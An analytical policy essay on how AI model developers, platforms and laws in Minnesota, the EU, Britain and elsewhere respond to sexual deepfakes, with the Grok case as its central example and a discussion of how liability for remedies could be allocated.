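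Such a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of victims reporting harm to their mental health from a third, the figure in the ten-country survey, to a quarter. If half of them dropped out, it would have to start with about 1,850 people in total, less than a fifth of the number South Korea's centre helped in 2024. Singapore's Commission could run a cheaper trial by giving a random half of its complainants the estimated response time that victims have asked for.

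## What model developers can do after abuse is reported

The company whose model made a sexual deepfake may hold the best proof that the picture is fake. If it kept the original photograph, the user's instruction and the result, it can confirm in writing that the woman never posed for the picture. The Australian victim who did not know how to prove to a police officer that a picture was fake had no such confirmation. The company can also stop the user from making more with its model, but it cannot recall copies posted on another company's site or saved on a phone.

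### A complaint, step by step

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to an AI service where he has an account. He makes 12 fake nudes of her and posts one on a forum. The colleague finds it, guesses which service he used and writes to the developer, attaching the fake and the original photograph.

The developer first has to establish whether its system made the picture.

| Evidence | What it can establish | When it fails |
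|---|---|---|
| Log of the pictures the model made | Which account made this picture, and when | The company has deleted the log or never kept one |
| Log of the photographs users uploaded | Every fake that users made from her photograph | The abuser used a photograph she doesn't have |
| Signed provenance data attached to the file | Which tool produced the file | Someone takes a screenshot, or a site strips the data |
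| Invisible watermark in the pixels | Which company's model made the picture | Someone edits the picture heavily or redraws it with another model |
| Software that guesses whether a picture looks AI-made | Very little | Often, and it cannot name the maker |

The developer's logs are the strongest evidence. A developer that stores a perceptual hash of each image it generates can search for the forum image in seconds. If it also searches its uploads for the holiday photograph, it can find all 12 fakes made from it, including the 11 the victim has never seen. A platform cannot do that, because it only has what people post there.

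But some companies delete users' pictures from their logs after about 30 days, for good privacy reasons, and a victim may not learn of a fake until much later. The New Jersey girl was 14 when her classmate made the picture and 17 when she sued.

Provenance data, such as the industry standard Content Credentials, is a signed record of how a file was made. The signature is hard to forge, so finding one is good evidence of the file's origin, but a screenshot of the picture doesn't include it. Watermarks such as Google's SynthID are slight changes to the picture itself, so they usually survive compression and light cropping. A missing record or watermark doesn't prove that the picture came from somewhere else.

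A watermark can be reliable enough to identify the company but not the user. Suppose it carries 48 bits and the developer accepts a picture as its own if at least 41 match. An unmarked picture would pass by chance about once in 3.2 million times, which is reliable enough. But if the developer gives each of its 10 million accounts a different 48-bit code and looks for the nearest one, about three accounts would match an unmarked picture by chance at the same threshold. Suspending an account on that basis could punish a stranger. To identify a user, the developer needs a longer code, a stricter match or, preferably, a log.

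The European Union requires generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that artificial content can be detected. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), this has applied since 2 December 2026 even to systems that were already on the market before August, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Such a mark would help a victim show that a picture is fake, but it need not reveal who made the picture.

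Once the developer has confirmed the origin, it should prevent further images of her. Blocking uploads that match the holiday photograph is easy, but the man can get round it by using another photograph. Blocking her name works only if he types it. Recognising her face would catch more, but with the same errors and privacy problems as face matching on platforms. A model that refuses to undress any real person protects her better than any of these measures, and she doesn't have to complain first.

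The developer can suspend the account within minutes, but a free account is easy to replace, so suspension works better if the service has a verified phone number or a payment card. The developer should save the evidence before suspending the account. American law requires companies that report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to keep the contents of the report for a year, but there is no similar rule for pictures of adults. The account holder's name should go to the police or a court and not directly to the complainant, who might be a stalker posing as a victim.

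Finally, with her consent, the developer can send hashes of all 12 fakes to the platforms. This partly fixes the main weakness of hash lists, which is that a victim can only hash pictures she has. The forum picture will still be online until the forum removes it, and platforms that don't use the hashes won't detect the other 11.

No developer appears to publish how many such complaints it receives or how long it takes to answer them.

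### Apps and open-weight models

The steps above assume a closed model, meaning it runs on the developer's computers and people use it through an account, but many nudification tools work differently.

| | Closed model behind an account | App built on another company's model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the origin | Yes, from logs | The developer can trace the app, and only the app knows its user | Only if the user left a watermark in place |
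| Stop further images of her | Yes | Yes, until the app changes models | No |
| Suspend the user | Yes | The developer can cut off the whole app | No |
| Preserve evidence | Yes | The two companies each hold part of it | The evidence is on the user's own computer |
| Send hashes | Of every version | Of every version, if either company kept them | Only of copies the victim has found |

An app that pays for access to another company's model sends its requests under its own account, so the developer sees one customer and perhaps thousands of pictures. Cutting off that customer stops all of the app's users at once, which is a stronger step than suspending a single user. But the operator can then move to another supplier or to an open-weight model, and the victim will often not know which app to complain about.

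The developer of an open-weight model has no user accounts or logs. Users can also turn off the watermark. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image model, they could do this by deleting a line of code. The developer can train the next version to refuse abusive requests, but people can keep using the old one.

Sharing sites can still remove the add-on. An ordinary image model has not learned what a private person looks like, so abusers train a small extra file on photographs of her and load it alongside the model. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found in 2025 that 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a home computer were enough. They counted nearly 35,000 downloadable files made to imitate identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded the files almost 15 million times, an average of about 430 times each, so removing one from a sharing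 site can leave hundreds of copies in use.

Civitai, the site that hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from its payment processors. Two months later, the technology news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 such models on Hugging Face, a larger sharing site where users had moved them. A sharing site can recognise an identical file when someone uploads it again, but a user can train a new one in 15 minutes. The American removal duty does not cover these files because they are not images, though it may cover the nude samples that uploaders post to advertise them.

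### Grok

Grok is the largest known test of a developer's response to abuse. Conditions for responding were unusually favourable because xAI ran the model and its sister company X ran the platform.

xAI launched the feature for editing pictures on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). A study by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week to 1 January. People appeared in "minimal attire" in 53% of the pictures, and 81% of these showed women, Computer Weekly reports. The estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days works out at about 190 a minute.

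xAI could not have handled that many pictures through individual complaints. If one picture in a hundred had led to a complaint, and each complaint had taken five minutes to read, xAI would have needed about 28 people working full days just to read them. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

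| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | X limits Grok's picture tools on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and lift the blocks within weeks |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation into X |
| By 15 January | X says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its investigation |
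| 26 March | The Amsterdam court gives its order |
| July | xAI is suing users and asks a court to block Minnesota's law |
| 2 October | A US appeals court suspends Minnesota's law |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation |

Limiting the feature to subscribers meant that X had payment details for whoever misused it, but the British government objected that this turned the abuse into a premium service. The mid-January measures came 17 days after the launch and were partial. X promised to stop Grok from undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). This leaves a woman unprotected if the man making the picture lives somewhere with weaker laws. Fontana and colleagues were still finding new sexualised pictures of real people in late March.

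Grok posted its replies on X from its own account, so X could have listed every picture in them, hidden all the pictures and restored the harmless ones after a check. Few companies can do this, but there is no sign that X did. It had no control over copies that people had saved or posted elsewhere.

The Amsterdam order protects people living in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) points out that Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The foundation therefore concludes that xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, and its lawyer told Jahangir the same. A platform can geofence a post because it knows roughly where the viewer is, but a developer does not know where the person pictured lives, so the only safe way to obey a national order is to refuse such requests everywhere. The companies must also confirm to Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

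The regulators have been much slower than the court. By 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case it had opened more than ten months earlier. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its service mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Since the EU requires large platforms to assess such risks themselves, she argues that the Commission should use this case to stop them from leaving out whatever they choose.

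In October, Ofcom dropped the questions about children's access to pornography from its investigation into X, after X had changed its age checks, to concentrate on illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had not yet issued provisional findings, and X has a right to reply to those before any decision. X could be fined, and a court could order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to cut the site off. The case covers only Grok on X. Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok app over pictures it generates, because the Online Safety Act does not cover them, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that Britain's data protection regulator has a parallel case.

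Victims have also filed their own lawsuits. Besides the group of women in California and Jess Asato in London, anonymous claimants filed two federal suits in Arkansas in late July, according to a court filing by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Claimants elsewhere accuse xAI of training its model on child sexual abuse material and leaving out industry-standard safeguards. These are allegations, and the cases will take years.

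xAI says that its tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. It has begun suing users whom it accuses of evading them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That may deter some people, and it shows that the company can trace pictures to accounts when it wants to. Meanwhile SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February, listed Grok's sexually permissive "spicy" mode as a risk in the papers for its share offering, according to a WIRED report cited in the Minnesota filing.

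### Minnesota bans the product

Minnesota's legislature passed its nudification ban by 197 votes to 1, and it became law on 7 May 2026. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. On 31 July and again on 4 September, a judge refused to suspend the law, but the appeals court later suspended it.

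American courts allow a law that restricts speech because of its content only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. xAI accepts that Minnesota has a compelling interest but objects to the means. According to MLex's *xAI sues Minnesota over state law barring deepfake nude images* (2026), the company says that the ban also covers consensual and non-sexual pictures. Mealey's *X.AI Sues, Seeks To Block Minnesota 'Nudification' Law* (2026) reports that xAI also argues that a platform would be liable even after taking state-of-the-art precautions in good faith.

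Masnick (2026) supports the first objection with an earlier Minnesota case. In 2020 the state's supreme court upheld a law against spreading private sexual images, relying on the law's limits. The sender had to act intentionally and without consent, the person pictured had to have a reasonable expectation of privacy, and there were seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, journalism and science. The nudification ban makes no exception for consent, so an artist who asks a program to paint her own nude portrait from a clothed photograph would put the program's operator in breach.

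The best argument for a ban with no consent exception is that a tool cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented. If operators could rely on consent, every nudification site would add a box for the user to tick, and the ban would achieve nothing. Masnick also objects that the definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, but this lets the ban cover pictures in which Grok puts a clothed woman in a bikini. Neither point explains why the state could not have required real proof of consent.

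The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026), so his ruling is weak evidence that the law is constitutional. The appeals court's order is also only provisional.

### The European ban

The EU added its own ban to the AI Act in July 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. It covers AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It includes audio, so it would cover a cloned voice in a fake sex recording but not one asking for money.

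Selling a system intended to make abusive images is illegal. Selling a general image tool is illegal only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislature's published reasoning, suggests filters, refusal training and ways for people to report misuse.

These limits answer most of xAI's complaints about Minnesota. Consent makes a picture lawful, and good safeguards protect the company. According to the recitals, this narrow scope justifies the ban's limit on free expression. A system built to make nudes must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, so a ticked box should not be enough. However, the ban leaves out partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so many of the Grok bikini pictures would be legal under it.

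Some critics agree with the ban's aim but dislike its method. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, calls the ban rushed and says lawmakers bypassed the AI Act's procedure for adding prohibitions. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced the old ones against X. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026) in effect replies that existing law mostly deals with how pictures spread on platforms, and that somebody has to deal with how people make them. Both points seem right to me. The Digital Services Act could have stopped Grok on X, but it has little power over a small site that makes a picture and gives it to one customer.

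Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon its ban on them took effect, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The one that was no longer online was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too early to judge the ban, but the operators had known the date for months.

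The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher figure, but small and medium-sized firms face the lower one, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business.

Such sites may be affected more by pressure on the companies that bring them customers. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification tools off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

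The ban is less effective against open-weight models because it applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model on its own as a component of a system. It may therefore not cover a developer that only publishes weights, though it does cover anyone who builds an app on them. Under the recitals, a provider's duty to correct misuse also depends on how it released the system, for example as open source.

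### The British offences

Britain has focused on individual offenders. Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one. Typing the request to Grok can be enough, and the victim does not have to show that anyone shared the image.

In December 2025, ministers announced a separate offence of making or supplying nudification tools. The next month, during the Grok scandal, they said they would add it to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill also contained an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. That offence could apply to an add-on file as well as a finished app, whereas the European wording may miss add-on files.

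### Does any of this give a victim a quick remedy?

None of these laws sets a deadline by which a developer must answer a victim.

| | Minnesota | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who breaks the law | Operators who let users make such pictures | Providers of the tool, and professional users who make such pictures | Whoever makes or requests a picture; suppliers of tools, under the planned offence |
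| Position | Suspended since 2 October 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 | Offence of making or requesting in force since February 2026 |
| With the person's consent | Still banned | Lawful | Lawful |
| What a victim can do | Sue the operator for damages and an injunction, or ask the attorney general to act | Complain to an authority, or go to court | Go to the police |
| Deadline for an answer | None | None | None |

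Minnesota's ban lets the person pictured sue whoever runs the tool, but the law is on hold, and a lawsuit would bring the usual delays. The European ban comes closest to a quick remedy among those now in force. Individuals can use an online form to complain about systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, complain to a national authority about the rest, or enforce the ban directly in court. An authority could make a company fix its tool, which would protect other women but wouldn't remove the picture already on the forum. The ban probably doesn't apply to a schoolboy who makes a fake at home, because the AI Act does not count private use as "deploying" a system. His victim would have to rely on national law.

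To comply with the law, the provider of a general tool needs safeguards that correct "observed or reported misuse". A developer that ignored a woman's report and let the same user continue would have trouble arguing that its safeguards were adequate. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. It could make the requirement more useful by explaining in the guidelines what correcting reported misuse means, for example that a provider should block the reported photograph within a day, keep the logs, and tell the victim what it found.

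## Should developers or platforms owe the remedy?

The person who makes a sexual deepfake could most easily prevent the harm. But in more than half of cases the victim doesn't know who that person is, according to testimony that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Lawmakers therefore have to decide which of the companies involved should act. So far they have set deadlines for platforms but not for model developers.

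### The case for platforms

Platforms host the copies of an abusive image, so they can remove it for everyone who uses their sites. A developer can delete only what is on its own servers. If an image is on ten sites, making the developer responsible for removal would not help, because the developer would have to ask the same ten sites to take it down.

Platforms can also act quickly. In the Michigan audit, X removed pictures within about a day when the reports cited copyright, but left up those reported as non-consensual nudity. This suggests that X was able to remove the second group but unwilling to, and a penalty can change that. A developer can't delete a post on someone else's site, even under threat of a penalty.

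A victim who has found the picture usually knows which platform it is on but may not know which model made it. Platforms are therefore easier for her to identify than developers, but only once she has found the picture. The Minnesota filing quotes Mallory Jones, who did not know for over seven months that a man had posted fakes of her on several pornography sites. A developer with good records could have noticed the fakes earlier, but it would not have known who she was or how to contact her.

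Finally, a platform doesn't need to know how someone made the picture, so it can remove a leaked photograph and a fake under the same rule. It is unfair that a volunteer who runs a forum has to remove images made with a developer's product while the developer keeps the subscription fee, but the two can settle that between themselves after the picture is down.

### The case for developers

The case for making a developer compensate victims is stronger when it runs its model as a service, because it carries out every request on its own computers and can refuse any of them. Developers profit from the capability, but so do the makers of cameras and photo-editing software, whom nobody expects to compensate victims, and a camera maker never sees the pictures its customers take. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represents young people suing xAI, says that one girl's stepfather used Grok to make roughly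 7,000 sexual images from a single photograph of her. The developer of an open-weight model is much more like a camera maker, since it never sees what a home user does with the model.

One change to a model can prevent many abusive images. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota before a judge first ruled on the company's request for an injunction in September. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a developer can keep sexual material out of the training data, reject requests for it, and use software to check each finished picture before the user sees it.

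Checking the finished picture is probably best for lawful users, because it judges what the model made and ignores how they phrased the request. xAI objects that complying with Minnesota's law would require it to block harmless pictures, such as shirtless men, swimwear and two politicians as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). These examples suggest that the state defined nudity too broadly, but a developer could still refuse realistic nudes of identifiable people and allow the wrestlers. A refusal may stop a schoolboy, although a determined abuser will switch to another tool. Nobody appears to have measured how many schoolboys give up after a refusal.

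The developer may also have the only record of who made the picture. xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which led to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports, although arrests can follow reports by many months. The claimants' lawyers say that NCMEC found 90% of xAI's reports unusable by the police because they lacked information about the user. They allege that in the stepfather's case xAI reported only the original photograph, not the images Grok had made, and did not answer investigators for weeks.

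A record therefore helps only if the developer hands it to the police. A store of everyone's pictures would also be a privacy disaster if it leaked. A developer could limit that risk by keeping only the pictures that its software flags or a victim reports.

### The cheapest way to avoid harm

The economics of accidents offers a way to weigh these arguments. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a railway could prevent crashes at a crossing with one barrier, while drivers could do so only by stopping and walking to the track to look. If the railway has to pay for crashes, it will build the barrier. If the drivers have to pay, the railway may not build it, and the drivers will spend far more effort to prevent fewer crashes.

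In theory the drivers could pay the railway to build the barrier, so the outcome would be the same whoever was liable. But a victim of AI-generated abuse cannot bargain in advance with every company that might process her photograph, so it matters a great deal whom the law makes liable.

This example uses invented figures to show how the costs relate. Suppose that users of one hosted model would make 100,000 abusive fakes a year, and that ten copies of each would end up online. A filter that costs $1 million a year to run stops 90% of the fakes, but it also wrongly refuses lawful requests worth $200,000 a year to the people who made them. Platforms spend $3 to remove each copy.

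| Approach | Cost of filter | Cost of removal | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal only | – | $3 million | $3 million | People see 100,000 fakes before they come down |
| Filter only | $1.2 million | – | $1.2 million | 10,000 fakes appear and stay up |
| Both | $1.2 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | 10,000 fakes appear and come down |

Prevention costs about $13 per fake and removal $30, so the developer can avoid the harm most cheaply before the picture exists. Once the picture is online, the developer cannot remove it, and the platform can limit the remaining harm most cheaply. Making either company liable for all the harm would weaken the other's incentive to act. If developers paid for all of it, platforms could take a week over each report without paying for the delay.

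Many users of an open-weight model would switch the filter off. If the filter stopped only 20% of the fakes, preventing each one would cost $60. That is still very little compared with the harm a fake nude can do, so the principle supports requiring safeguards before release, but not making the developer answer for each picture afterwards, when the developer can do nothing about it.

### Who is liable under American law

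In the United States, Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. This leaves most of the liability for an upload with the uploader. If a man posts a fake nude on a social network, the woman it depicts can sue him but usually not the network, even if the network ignored her report. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't give her a claim against the network either.

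Section 230 also limits what states can do. A federal judge held that California violated it by requiring social networks to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report (Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*). A state removal deadline for sexual deepfakes would probably face the same challenge. App stores benefit too. A California judge dismissed a claim that Google falsely advertised its Play Store as safe while it carried scam apps, though the claimants may try again (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

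Section 230 immunity covers only information that someone else supplied, and Congress defined a supplier as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) explains that courts developed the rule for cases in which a user posts content and the platform only hosts it. An image made by the platform's own model does not fit that arrangement. One expert told Fortune (2025) that immunity often still applies when an AI system only extracts quotations or snippets, as a search engine does.

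Two cases about scam advertisements on Facebook suggest that courts may treat a platform that helps to write an advertisement differently from one that only spreads it. In the first, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because its generative AI had allegedly helped to write the advertisements. In the second, the claimants complained about how Facebook's algorithm had spread the advertisements, and the defence succeeded. The claimants in the first case later lost because federal securities law overrode their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog.

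xAI could argue that the user creates the picture, since he supplies the photograph and the instruction. In their complaint, the young people suing it reply that the model builds the image from visual noise and that the user controls none of the steps after his request. They seem to have the better argument. The naked body is what makes the picture abusive, and the model supplied it. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, raises a related problem, which is that people on X also ask Grok whether viral material is genuine. If Grok told them that a fake nude was real, the company would have added a false statement of its own.

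Even without immunity, a victim still needs a law that makes the developer liable. The claimants against xAI rely on more than a dozen legal grounds, including defective design and federal laws on child sexual abuse material. One is the allegation that xAI profited from sex trafficking, probably included in part because Congress has removed Section 230 immunity for some trafficking claims. Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* creates a more direct claim, which would let the person pictured recover up to three times her actual losses from whoever owns or controls the tool. The statute leaves Section 230 unchanged and is on hold.

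### Europe and British Columbia

European Union law protects hosts from liability only for information that a user supplied, so a picture generated by the host's own chatbot probably falls outside this protection.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the protection further in December 2025, in a case against Russmedia, which ran a Romanian classified advertising site. Somebody had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that data protection law required the operator to check, before publishing such a sensitive advertisement, that the person placing it was the person shown or had that person's consent. The hosting exemption did not remove this duty. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling extends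 to social networks. If it does, platforms would have some duty to prevent abuse as well as remove it.

By 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a directive that treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes its developer liable if a defect causes injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist who shares a model. A victim would still have to persuade a court that a model without good safeguards is defective even though a user misused it on purpose.

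In British Columbia, a tribunal can order an internet intermediary to remove an intimate image even if the intermediary was not at fault, and can penalise it for refusing, as it did with X. The province's act defines an intermediary as an organisation that hosts or indexes other people's content, according to Fasken (2024). Blakes explains that an intermediary owes no damages if it has taken reasonable steps against the unlawful sharing of intimate images on its service, but Osler points out that the act does not make clear what those steps are.

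The protection may not cover a developer whose model makes the picture, because the developer is not hosting someone else's content. But the developer may not need it, because the act deals mainly with people who share images, and giving a fake to the user who asked for it may not count as sharing under the act.

### A chatbot inside a social network

A woman posts a photograph on X, and a stranger replies by asking Grok to remove her clothes. Grok posts the result publicly under her photograph. Women suing xAI describe this kind of abuse in court filings, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. One of them found the altered picture the next day and reported it to X.

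The duty should fall on SpaceX, whose corporate structure now includes X, xAI and Grok (Stanciuc 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). One report should be enough for the company to hide the picture, find any others that Grok made from the same photograph, stop the user and save the records. When X and xAI were separate companies, X could have argued that Grok's pictures were another company's content. That argument is harder to make now, though a court might still treat the subsidiaries separately. If someone else downloads and reposts the picture, X is an ordinary host of that copy and probably owes the woman removal but no damages.

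Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits over the pictures on 23 November 2026, alleging that the company misled people about Grok's safety. The Google case shows that Section 230 can defeat a claim about safety promises, but that case involved scam apps made by other people, whereas Grok made these pictures itself.

The women's lawsuit shows why victims need a duty they can rely on without going to court. The judge refused the company's request to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The women had to win that argument before the court could consider what they were owed.

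### An app built on a rented model

In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user told a girl in Tennessee that there were fake nudes of her on a Discord server. By her account, the server also held pictures of at least 18 other girls, many from her school, and the man who made them had traded hers in Telegram groups with hundreds of members. The police told another victim's mother that the phone app he used ran on Grok, and the claimants allege that xAI's servers produced every picture.

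If that is right, xAI should owe these girls every remedy except removing copies from other companies' services. It could check each picture before sending it to the app, trace which customer had asked for it and cut them off. The app's operator is also at fault and should be liable alongside xAI, but it may be abroad and have no money. According to Quartz, the claimants say xAI licensed Grok to developers, often outside the United States, to distance itself from liability. If licensing a model shifted liability, every model developer would have a reason to do it.

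Discord and Telegram should have to remove the pictures and groups that people report to them. They cannot reasonably owe more for private chats, since finding unreported pictures would mean scanning everyone's messages. The developer matters more here than in the first case because no platform learns of the abuse until a member of the chat reports it.

Tracing the pictures to xAI was the hard part. A second girl learned of her pictures through the police investigation in February, more than two months after the first girl did. Lawmakers could shorten that search by requiring every image app to name the company whose model it uses and to pass complaints on to that company.

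### An open-weight model and a foreign site

Suppose a man uses an open-weight model on his own computer to make a fake nude of a colleague, then posts it on a foreign pornography site. Under almost any sensible rule, the site's operator would have to remove it. If the operator ignores her request, search engines should have to drop the page from their results, starting with Google, because most people would look for her there. American law does not clearly require search engines to do this.

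The developer cannot stop or identify the man, but it should answer for how it released the model. Lieff Cabraser's clients are suing Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, on this basis. They allege that it trained early versions on a dataset known to contain child sexual abuse material, and that when a version with stronger restrictions proved less popular, it removed those restrictions from the next one. If they prove this, damages would be fair, but they would come years after the pictures appeared.

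Minnesota's statute shows how hard it is to write a rule for released models. It applies to anyone who "owns or controls" software and lets a user download it to make such pictures. A developer arguably still owns a model after releasing it, but no longer controls the copies. The statute also exempts tools that require technical skill from the user. That exemption might cover a model run at home, but somebody could package the same model into an app that requires no skill.

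### Five ways to share the duty

The ratings below are for a law that covers all the companies in the chain and lets victims get a picture removed without a lawyer.

| Allocation | Speed for the victim | Finding the defendant | Small firms and open models | Risk to lawful speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform only | Hours or days, if the platform obeys | Easy | Hard on volunteer forums, no burden on open models | Platforms remove lawful posts |
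| Developer only | Little help with existing copies | Often impossible | Could end open releases | Models refuse lawful requests |
| Duties by stage | As fast as platform only, and fewer new fakes | Easy for removal, harder for records | Manageable if the duty on open models ends at release | Both risks, each smaller |
| Joint liability, then contribution | No faster for removal, better for money | She needs to find only one company | One award could bankrupt a small firm | Every company becomes more cautious |
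| Industry-funded body | Depends on its staff | One address for everything | Mild, if small firms pay little | Low if it only pays compensation |

Making platforms solely responsible is simple and close to present American law, but it would give developers no legal reason to add filters. Making developers solely responsible would leave the picture online. It would also affect speech less visibly, because users can notice and complain when a platform removes a post, but a model's refusal leaves nothing to restore. An artist refused by one tool could try another, unless every developer faced the same liability and blocked the same requests.

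Under joint liability, a victim can collect her whole award from any company that shares the blame, and that company can then recover part of the money from the others through a claim called contribution. If the company behind an app can't pay, a developer that supplied it and shares the blame bears the loss instead of the victim. Developers can protect themselves by checking their customers.

Dividing damages between a developer and a platform is harder. Suppose a court awards a victim $20,000. She reported the picture a day after it appeared, and the platform had 48 hours to remove it but took four days. If views halve every 24 hours, only about 10% of the picture's views came between the deadline and the removal. If the companies split the award by views, the platform would owe about $1,900, so the two-day delay would cost it little. With a six-hour deadline, its share would be about $8,000.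 A fixed penalty for each late removal would give it a stronger reason to act quickly.

In the United States, a developer that sues a platform for contribution might recover nothing. A company can usually claim contribution only from someone who is also liable to the victim, and Section 230 protects most platforms from that liability. The developer would then pay for the platform's delay as well as its own failure.

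Penalties can also be too large to allocate sensibly. xAI calculates that 100,000 prohibited images would cost it $50 billion in Minnesota, at $500,000 each. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but a small company could not take the risk and might stop offering image tools.

An industry-funded body could pay victims when nobody can identify who made the picture or the app has no money. Minnesota's legislature took a small step in this direction by reserving any penalties for organisations that help victims of crime. A flat levy would do little to prevent abuse, because careful and careless companies would pay the same. The body could instead charge developers according to how many abusive pictures it traced to their models, and platforms according to how many removals they completed late, much as insurers charge more to drivers who crash. It would have to spread the cost of untraceable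 pictures across all the companies.

Of the five options, assigning duties by stage is the best for removal. Platforms should take down what they host, and whoever runs the model should block further fakes, keep the records and answer the victim by a deadline. For an open-weight model, the developer's duty should end with a careful release. Joint liability is worth adding for an app and the developer that rents it a model, because the victim cannot tell which of them failed and the developer chose its customer. Extending it to every platform that hosted a copy would make small forums liable for pictures they had removed on time.
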